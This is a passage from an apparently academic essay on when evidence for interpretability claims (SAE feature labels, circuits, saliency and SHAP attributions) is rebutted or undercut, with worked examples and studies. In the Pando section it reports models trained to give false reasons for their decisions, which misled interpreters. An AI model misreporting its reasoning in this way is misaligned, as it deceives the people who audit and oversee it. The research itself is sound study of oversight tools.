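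The share of labels that the check rebuts therefore depends on how one interprets a label's claim. Only 2 of the 50 (4%) were plainly false. Adding the labels that were too broad or too narrow brings the figure to 18%, and also adding the output features brings it to 32%. All three figures are imprecise because the sample is small, but the difference between 4% and 32% comes from how the labels are interpreted and would remain in a larger sample.

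### One unit with several meanings

Delphi gave another of the 50 features the label "The phrase 'so far'". The human explanation also included "thus far" and "to date". If the human explanation is right, Delphi's label is true but incomplete. The additional triggers contradict only the stronger claim that the feature responds to nothing but "so far". In general, evidence of a second meaning rebuts the claim that a feature responds only to C, but not the claim that it responds to C.

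Leaving "only" out of a label does not solve the problem, because people often reason from a feature's activity back to its meaning, and that requires the feature to respond to nothing else. In Barez's hypothetical diagnosis, the interpreter saw that lung-infection features were active and inferred that the model was giving weight to lung infection. That inference would be much weaker if the features also responded to any mention of the chest. A second meaning can therefore weaken an attribution claim that relies on a label, even if the label is still true.

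*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. A user who treats every activation as a reference to Colorado would usually be right. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of the exceptions.

Until recently, most researchers believed that neurons commonly mix unrelated meanings, and this belief was a major reason for building SAEs. Their best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to publish that example, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this and other evidence. He now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black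 Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata later revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Even under this reinterpretation, the neuron's response to cars rebuts the claim that it responds only to cats. But the reinterpretation replaces two apparently unrelated labels with one that yields new predictions, and those could have failed, for example if the neuron had not responded to the pool table. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a similar case from the essay, in which a neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Once decoded and translated, these turned out to contain "pr" words as well. They had looked like counterexamples to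 the label because the observer couldn't read them.

Word forms can cause the opposite confusion. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) considers a neuron that is active for both lenders and riversides. Standard measures would count this as a mixture of two concepts, although the neuron may just be responding to the word "bank". Its activity for riversides would rebut the label "finance" but not the label "the word 'bank'".

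Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He has also re-examined the GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI labelled in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, whereas the earlier project could interpret only 1.7%. The two figures use different standards, so the increase does not measure how much labels have improved.

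The 90% figure does not show that "only C" is true of 90% of poles, because Cammarata allows a main job to have offshoots. One of his neurons began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as one job because each step is a natural extension of the last, but "do it yourself" would still rebut the label "only text containing 'iy'". He also says that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations, since a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He says that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have multiple meanings.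 When someone needs a label to be exclusive, Nanda's stricter standard is the relevant one for rebutting it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the model's computation. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not count as a mixture on this measure, though it would still contradict an "only" label.

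One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem to mix computer security with the Bible, but its output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. The Gospel prompt would rebut the claim that the neuron responds only to computer security, but neither prompt counts against the claim that it adds "John".

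These results are about neurons, whereas most labels of the kind discussed here describe SAE features and similar learned directions. Some of those do seem to combine unrelated things. For one feature in Qwen3-4B, SAGE produced two separate descriptions: the word "amnesty", and the group "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". All four words contain the letters m, s and t in that order, but so do "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which SAGE lists as near misses that the feature ignores. There may be a unifying explanation, as there was for the "pr" neuron. Until somebody finds one, the second group is good evidence against the label "only 'amnesty'".

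### A head that does its job less than half the time

Circuit claims raise the same issue, but the main ambiguity is which inputs they cover. Earlier work on the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, a small research model, had described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, one that attends from each token to the token before it. When Haklay and colleagues gave this head to their agent, which plans its own experiments, the agent did not consistently find that pattern. The researchers then examined the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

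This is strong evidence against the claim that head 2.6 is a previous-token head in general. Such a head should attend mainly to the previous token nearly everywhere, and this one usually attends more to something else. But 42% is far more than expected from a head with no preference among dozens of earlier tokens, so the label has some basis.

The original claim came from a study of one task, however, and a circuit claim normally describes what a component does on the task studied. The Pile contains few sentences like the ones in that task, such as those about John giving Mary a drink. Head 2.6 could reliably attend to the previous token in such sentences and behave differently elsewhere. Even on the task, it might not need to attend to the previous token at every position. In the GPT-2 small circuit, Wang and colleagues gave previous-token heads a role at one position, the word just after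 the first mention of the repeated name.

The 42% figure therefore refutes the wide claim but is little evidence for or against the narrow one. The agent's experiments are more relevant to the narrow claim, because they started from task sentences, and they cast some doubt on it. But "did not consistently reveal" the pattern is a vague result, and the agent also wrote many sentences that departed from the task. Settling the matter would require measuring the head's attention at the relevant position across a large set of indirect-object sentences. The name "previous-token head" encourages the wide reading.

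Another comparison by Haklay and colleagues comes closer to a direct rebuttal. In a task where LLaMA-7B has to recall which object is in which box, earlier researchers had described a large group of heads as "value fetchers", which retrieve the right object. Haklay and colleagues found that several of these heads did not consistently behave as described. Each exception rebuts part of the claim if it assigns that role to every head, but a few exceptions may not matter if the claim is only that the group as a whole retrieves the object.

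Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that can count against a claim that certain heads share a function. They exchange part of one head's weights with the corresponding part of another's and measure how much the model's predictions change. Heads that do the same job should be nearly interchangeable. They summarise the results in a score from −1 to 1, which is high when heads are much more interchangeable within their groups than between them. The published groups for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small scored 0.21. Those for a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium scored 0.02, which is higher than the −0.28 for random groups but suggests that the boundaries between the published groups are blurred. The low score is only mild evidence against the published grouping, because heads in different layers receive different inputs and might not be interchangeable even if they do the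 same kind of work.

### When removing the cause changes nothing

The obvious way to challenge an attribution claim is to remove whatever it credits and see whether the output changes. In the diagnosis example, if we deleted the cough from the patient's details and the model still suggested a lung infection with the same confidence, the cough would seem not to have been responsible. Likewise, if researchers ablate a head or feature inside the model and the answer stays the same, that component apparently did not matter.

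This kind of rebuttal is weaker than it looks. The patient was also short of breath, which might lead the model to suggest an infection when no cough is present, even if the cough contributed when it was present. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that the model needed the cough, but not the weaker claim that the cough contributed.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. They removed all three name movers and expected the model to fail at the task, but its preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little in the normal run, started copying the right name to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers. Someone who saw only the 5% drop would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the name movers didn't matter.

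Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair. The ablation's small effect is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the name movers produce the answer. The discovery of the backups undercuts that defeater, because we can no longer infer that the heads did nothing from the fact that the output hardly changed. The original evidence about the name movers then counts again, just as the white swans did once Simon had discredited Herbert.

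Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later parts of the model often compensated for the lost effect, usually incompletely but sometimes too much, and the amount varied widely from one text to another. Part of the compensation came from the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the prediction and could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head and did so less once it was ablated.

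Self-repair is usually partial, so it can't explain every failed ablation. If researchers ablate a head on thousands of texts and find no average change, self-repair could explain this only if it offset the loss almost exactly, which is unlikely given Rushing and Nanda's evidence. Anyone who appeals to self-repair should also be able to identify the components that took over and show that their contribution rose after the ablation. Otherwise, people could defend any attribution claim against any negative result by citing self-repair.

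Wang and colleagues first identified the name movers with a more direct check. It measures only a head's direct effect on the final prediction, so later components cannot compensate. If a head that supposedly copies the answer straight to the output has no effect even then, self-repair cannot explain the missing effect and the rebuttal stands. The check would not be a fair test of a head that works by passing information to other heads, because it blocks that route too.

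A small effect can also have a simpler cause than self-repair. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Several of them may contribute at once, so removing one makes little difference even if the others don't compensate. A small effect from removing one neuron would rebut the claim that it alone stores the fact, but would be expected if it were one of many that help the model recall the fact.

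## Undercutting defeaters for feature labels and attributions

People usually infer that a feature label is right if a scorer given only that label can tell where the feature is active in new texts. This inference can fail even when the scorer is accurate, because the label may still be wrong, or may be right but support less than readers assume.

### Scores that do not need the label

The rule assumes that a scorer cannot do well without a good label. In October 2026, Chen tested this assumption for fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. The test used 500 random features from a GPT-2 small SAE and the 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for them, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. These scorers had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a one-line heuristic that uses neither the label nor the words of the passage reached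 0.979.

The rule works because of how the pipeline prepares its passages. The program cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the central, ninth token 91.3% of the time. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak. An inactive passage has no peak, so the program picks tokens to mark at random, but it resets its random number generator to the same starting value each time. The marks therefore fall in the same few positions across inactive passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

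Suppose a feature responds to days of the week. In an active passage, "Wednesday" is the ninth token and has the only mark. In an inactive passage about gardening, the marks are on tokens 3, 6, 12 and 14. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark" gets both passages right. Replacing the label with "types of fruit" changes neither the rule's answers nor its score, although the new label is wrong.

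The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is active. Inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, and a rule using only this count reached 0.969.

Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule of this kind. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of mark patterns on active passages and $P_-$ the distribution on inactive ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of patterns. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a rule answers yes with probability $q_+$ on active passages and $q_-$ on inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is

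$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q_+ + (1-q_-)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + q_+ - q_-\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\text{TV}\big)$$

The inequality holds because $q_+$ and $q_-$ are both probabilities of the set of patterns that the rule classifies as positive, so their difference cannot exceed TV. A balanced accuracy of 0.979 requires a TV of at least 0.958, so the two kinds of passage hardly ever have similar marks. If the program drew the marks for both kinds from the same distribution, TV would be 0 and no rule based on marks alone could do better than guessing. Chen has derived this remedy but has not yet built a test set with it.

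Similar shortcuts exist in other pipelines, although their form varies.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | AI scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (fuzzing) | Yes if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B (fuzzing) | Yes if the number of marks differs from the number on inactive passages | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings (fuzzing) | Yes if the 25th of 32 tokens has no mark | 0.978 | Not measured |
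| OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons (simulation) | Predict activity on the first five texts listed and none on the rest | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations rather than balanced accuracies. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first, but GPT-4 did not see this order when it made its predictions. Chen also found that, in Delphi, the explainer had seen 10 of each feature's 50 test passages when it wrote the label.

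Existing scores may still be useful, and Chen reports several results that favour them. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code and infer which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages were really in random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the AI scorer in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The rule that counts marks does not depend on their positions, so this doubt doesn't affect it.

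The scorers also seem not to have followed the ninth-token cue. In a smaller set of 50 features, the cue pointed to the wrong answer in 16 passages, and each of three scorers got 14 or 15 of them right. But 16 passages is a very small sample. The scorers also tended to do better on features where counting marks worked better, so they may have used the count.

The best evidence for the labels comes from test passages without the position cue. Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, then had Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, simulate the activity of 49 features. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right labels and at 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry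 information about activity. Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's own passages for the same features, but the features ranked in a similar order on both sets. The passages also differ in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the loss of the cue may not explain the whole drop.

A shortcut can weaken the evidence from a score even if no scorer took it. If an exam has the answers printed on the back, a high grade is poor evidence of what a candidate knows, even if this candidate never turned the paper over, because a candidate who knew nothing could have got the same grade. The examiner needs other evidence that the candidate did not look. Similarly, a score of 0.838 could come from a scorer that applied a good label or from one that had a useless label and usually followed the marks. In Pollock's terms, the shortcut is a reason to deny that the score would not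 be high unless the label were right.

Shuffling the labels is a good way to restore the inference, but only for the scorer tested, since other scorers might take a shortcut that ignores the label. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, and a version that never saw any labels achieved 83% of the full version's score. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if the scorer beats every rule that ignores the label and loses its advantage when the labels are shuffled. The second condition is more informative than the first, which seems too strict because a scorer that relies entirely on the label could still lose to a nearly perfect shortcut.

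### Good labels for untrained models

Even if the scorer uses the label, a high score can be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and graded the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart for the smallest models.

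As a control, Heap and colleagues ran a trained model but gave it a new random input vector each time a token occurred. Fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect that a feature has no pattern, but not reliably that the model has learned nothing.

A random network can produce features with good labels because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can then find features for individual words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy in bits is

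$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

A feature in a random network can have a true label. For example, a feature labelled "the word 'river'" may respond to exactly that word. Heap and colleagues' result undercuts the further inference from high average scores to the conclusion that the SAE has found concepts the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. The doubt is also much weaker for a feature that responds to several words with different spellings and a common meaning, because nothing in a fully random network would group them by meaning.

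### Scores that depend on the pipeline

Researchers often compare SAEs by their labels' scores and conclude that the higher-scoring SAE has more interpretable features. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much such comparisons depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. They used three types of SAE on each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text source, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the labels.

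Together, these four choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on every measure and for both models. In simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE had its largest share in detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% and the source of the texts for 50%.

Scores for individual features were also unstable. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

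$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the setting changes. In simulation, the estimated ICC between random draws was about zero for both models. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. This instability is hard to see in average scores because they change much less than the scores of individual features.

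Rewording a label should make little difference to its score if the meaning stays the same. This was true for simulation and detection, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93, but the ICCs for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27. A change in the source of the texts can justify a different score, because a feature that specialises in computer code may deserve a lower score on Wikipedia, but this reason doesn't apply to differences caused by the random draw of texts.

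The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the results are a good reason not to trust a label merely because it ranked near the top in a single run. Repeating the test with new draws would show whether the score is stable.

Researchers can also compare SAEs without using labels. Paulo and Belrose show a scorer four active passages and one inactive one, and ask it to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% by chance. This method removes the explainer's influence, but it can't test whether a particular label is true.

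### Predicting activity and explaining effects

A label might predict when a feature is active without explaining what the feature does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 GPT-2 neurons whose labels, produced by OpenAI, had simulation grades of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only half of the phrases that activated their neurons.

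Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can get high grades. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten texts, the five most activating and five random ones. The activating texts all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if a random text contains "2001". If a fraction $n$ of all texts do, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

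If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of exposing a label that is wrong about half of what it covers.

They then tested whether the neurons had the effects their labels suggest. When GPT-2 reads "The year after 2023 is", it should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests for verbs, places and other concepts, usually changing many neurons at once. On most tasks, choosing neurons by the grades of their labels worked no better than choosing them at random.

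Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron was enough, so a failed test on a single neuron may be unsurprising. But when they instead chose the same number of neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words, changing them had a much larger effect. The labels and grades were therefore a poor guide even to groups of neurons that did matter.

Later work on SAE features found a similar gap. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its colour, price and mileage, and decides whether to buy it using a rule that depends on only one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to infer the rule and predict further decisions.

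The table shows the results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The last column is an F1 score, which is high when the agent names most of the relevant facts and few irrelevant ones.

| Information added to the ten decisions | Decisions predicted correctly | Relevant facts identified (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
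| SAE features with labels | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, assigns each input a share of responsibility for the output. Both helped, but the other tools did not reliably improve on having no tool.

Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that whether a fact belonged to the rule strongly influenced relevance patching scores but had almost no influence on scores from SAE features, which separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than chance. A feature for colour can be active whenever the text mentions a colour, even if colour does not affect the decision. This undercuts the assumption in Barez's hypothetical diagnosis that strongly active lung-infection features show what the model's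 answer was based on.

The experiment may be somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the researchers used existing ones from before the models had learned the hidden rules. A separate problem is that an interpreter that can question the model may get its correct answer from what the model says about itself, even if the interpreter cites internal evidence. For models that had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the reason gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any internal tool. When models had learned to give false reasons, asking them reduced accuracy to 73.1%.

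### Attributions that do not track the model

Gradients are one way to attribute a model's output to parts of its input. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of such methods. A model's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any map that explains the model's behaviour. Two well-regarded methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), so a convincing map from either could look much the same for a model that had learned nothing.

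Later studies narrowed the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the maps changed for every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, and only one determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the correct object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random model. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but the choice of images may be partly responsible for the failure.

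A mathematical result raises a deeper problem for two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both compare the model's output on an input $x$ with its output on a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average over the training data. They divide the difference among the parts of the input so that the attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the whole:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

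The last term is the average output over the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness. A drawback of completeness is that it makes each attribution depend on how the model behaves far from the case in question.

A model with one input $t$ shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be $t=0$ and the case of interest $t=1$. If the model computes $f(t)=t-t^2$, its output is 0 at both points, so the attribution is 0, but the slope at $t=1$ is −1, so a slight increase in the input lowers the output. If the model computes $f(t)=2t-t^2$, the attribution is 1, but the slope at $t=1$ is 0, so a slight change in the input makes almost no difference. Both attributions are correct by definition, but it would be wrong to read them as measuring the effect of a slight change in the input.

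Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for almost any local behaviour. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that when a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method treats each one separately. Suppose that someone uses such a method to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near $x$. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of accepting the second description when it is true, and specificity the guaranteed chance of keeping the first when that is true. Then

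$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing does equally well. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near $x$ but have the same attribution, which is possible for any model class as flexible as ordinary neural networks.

This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might not resemble the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

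The researchers also proved that gradients work for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with different inputs, which is slower but measures the effect directly. As an example of how the difference can matter in practice, they cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values, the kind of attribution SHAP produces, to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result.

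### Damage from removing a feature

Ablation changes the model's computation and lets researchers measure the effect, so it seems to avoid these problems. If removing an SAE feature does a lot of damage to the model's predictions, they infer that the model relies heavily on what that feature represents. But Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the largest damage can come from the SAE itself.

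Many language models produce a few extremely large activations, which help control where attention goes. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. The SAE has to reproduce this direction, but it can do so in infinitely many ways. It often combines several features that each point partly along this direction and partly in other directions, so that the components in the other directions cancel out.

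With two dimensions, suppose that the SAE has to reproduce the activation (100, 0) and does so by adding two features:

$$(50,\ 30) + (50,\ -30) = (100,\ 0)$$

Removing the second feature leaves (50, 30). The second number should be 0, and the stray 30 can disrupt the rest of the model even if neither feature represents anything meaningful. Delisle and Tan checked that this was the main cause of the damage. In four models, removing only the parts that normally cancel reproduced 88% to 100% of it.

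In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match when researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. One would expect features that reflect something important in the model to reappear, so labels for the top 50 would mostly describe accidents of one training run.

The defeater applies only to some models and SAEs. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features reappeared. SAEs that penalise large feature activations also avoided the problem. For affected models, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. This raised the proportion of top features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving out the few features that point partly along the dominant direction had a similar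 effect on the ranking.

A feature's reappearance in another run does not prove that it does what its label describes. Using features from the corrected rankings to switch a model between "is" and "are" worked in at most 37.5% of cases in the three affected models tested, compared with 0% using features from the original rankings.

### What an inactive feature shows

In Barez's medical example, the interpreter saw that features for air travel were completely inactive and concluded that the model had discounted the patient's long flight. Even if those features were inactive, the conclusion may not follow.

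The label may cover more than the feature does. Huang and colleagues found a neuron labelled "days of the week" that responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in their test sentences. Likewise, an "air travel" feature might respond to airports and tickets but not to a patient who has "just taken a long flight". Suppose that such a feature is active in only 30% of cases where the model takes account of a flight, and never when the model ignores it. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely, and then saw that the feature was inactive, should raise the probability that the model ignored the flight to

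$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.59$$

This is only a small increase from 0.5.

The SAE may also have missed the relevant information. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variation in its activations, but nearly all of that variation lay along one dominant direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the rest. Many SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, 64 in this study, and set all others to zero. A weaker feature for air travel would then appear inactive even if the model's activations represented the flight.

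Another feature might carry the information instead. Respiratory infections spread easily in a crowded cabin, so the model could have treated the flight as a reason to suspect one, perhaps through a feature labelled "exposure to infection". The flight would then have contributed to the diagnosis, and the interpreter's report that the model discounted it would be false.

As with the cough, deleting the flight from the patient's details is a more direct test. If the probability of a lung infection or jet lag changes consistently across several wordings, the model took the flight into account, whether or not the air-travel features were active. If nothing changes, that is much better evidence that the model ignored the flight than an inactive feature is.

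## Undercutting defeaters for circuit claims

Researchers usually find a circuit by intervening on the model, so circuit claims avoid the main weakness of feature labels, which is that they rest mostly on correlations. To test a circuit, researchers ablate every component outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. A high score supports a circuit claim through the rule that a circuit that reproduces a behaviour by itself is usually the mechanism the model uses. When an AI interpreter describes the circuit, people often also rely on the rule that an interpreter is accurate if its descriptions agree with those of human experts. Either rule can fail even when the scores are correct.

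### Two circuits in one network

A network can contain several circuits that pass the same test. Suppose that a small network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four hidden units, each of which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- $p$: A or B (or both)
- $q$: A and B
- $r$: A but not B
- $s$: B but not A

The output is 1 if $p - q + r + s$ is greater than 0.4.

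| A | B | $p - q$ | $r + s$ | Full sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher sets $r$ and $s$ to zero, the remaining circuit is right on all four input combinations. The researcher might conclude that the network checks whether at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are. Another researcher sets $p$ and $q$ to zero, also gets a perfect score, and concludes that the network detects when either input is on without the other. Both measurements are correct, but neither circuit is the whole mechanism because the network does both calculations and adds the results.

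This example is artificial, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit inside it. Eighty-five circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

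As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. Networks trained on up to four tasks at once also had fewer explanations for each, and a language model learns far more than four. But a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

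### Different circuits in language models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for non-unique circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They found circuits with ACDC, a program that tests the connections between components and removes each one that barely affects the output. On each model, they ran ACDC three times for each of four ranges of word frequency and three times for a mixed set, which gave 75 circuits.

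Repeated runs on the same kind of words gave quite different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet the circuits were interchangeable in use. Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another run's data was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own data.

The circuits ACDC found for rare and common words also differed, which could suggest that the model had a separate mechanism for each. Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the connections found for only one frequency range and adding them to the core that all the circuits shared. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with words in their own range, but these improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The researchers also tested their method on small models trained to follow two separate rules, and it detected the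 difference.

How much this matters for a circuit claim depends on how detailed the claim is. ACDC kept roughly 2,300 connections in the largest model, and the claim that exactly these connections are the mechanism has lost its support. The claim that the model copies using previous-token heads and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, is much better supported, because those heads were concentrated in the shared core. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a good remedy. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

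Sometimes researchers can rule out every rival circuit of a given size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. The researchers replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word of one sentence with their outputs from another sentence that calls for a different name. A set of heads succeeded if the model then preferred the other sentence's name. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of heads out of more than 10,000 succeeded over 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small no pair did, and the smallest successful set had three heads. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal this difference.

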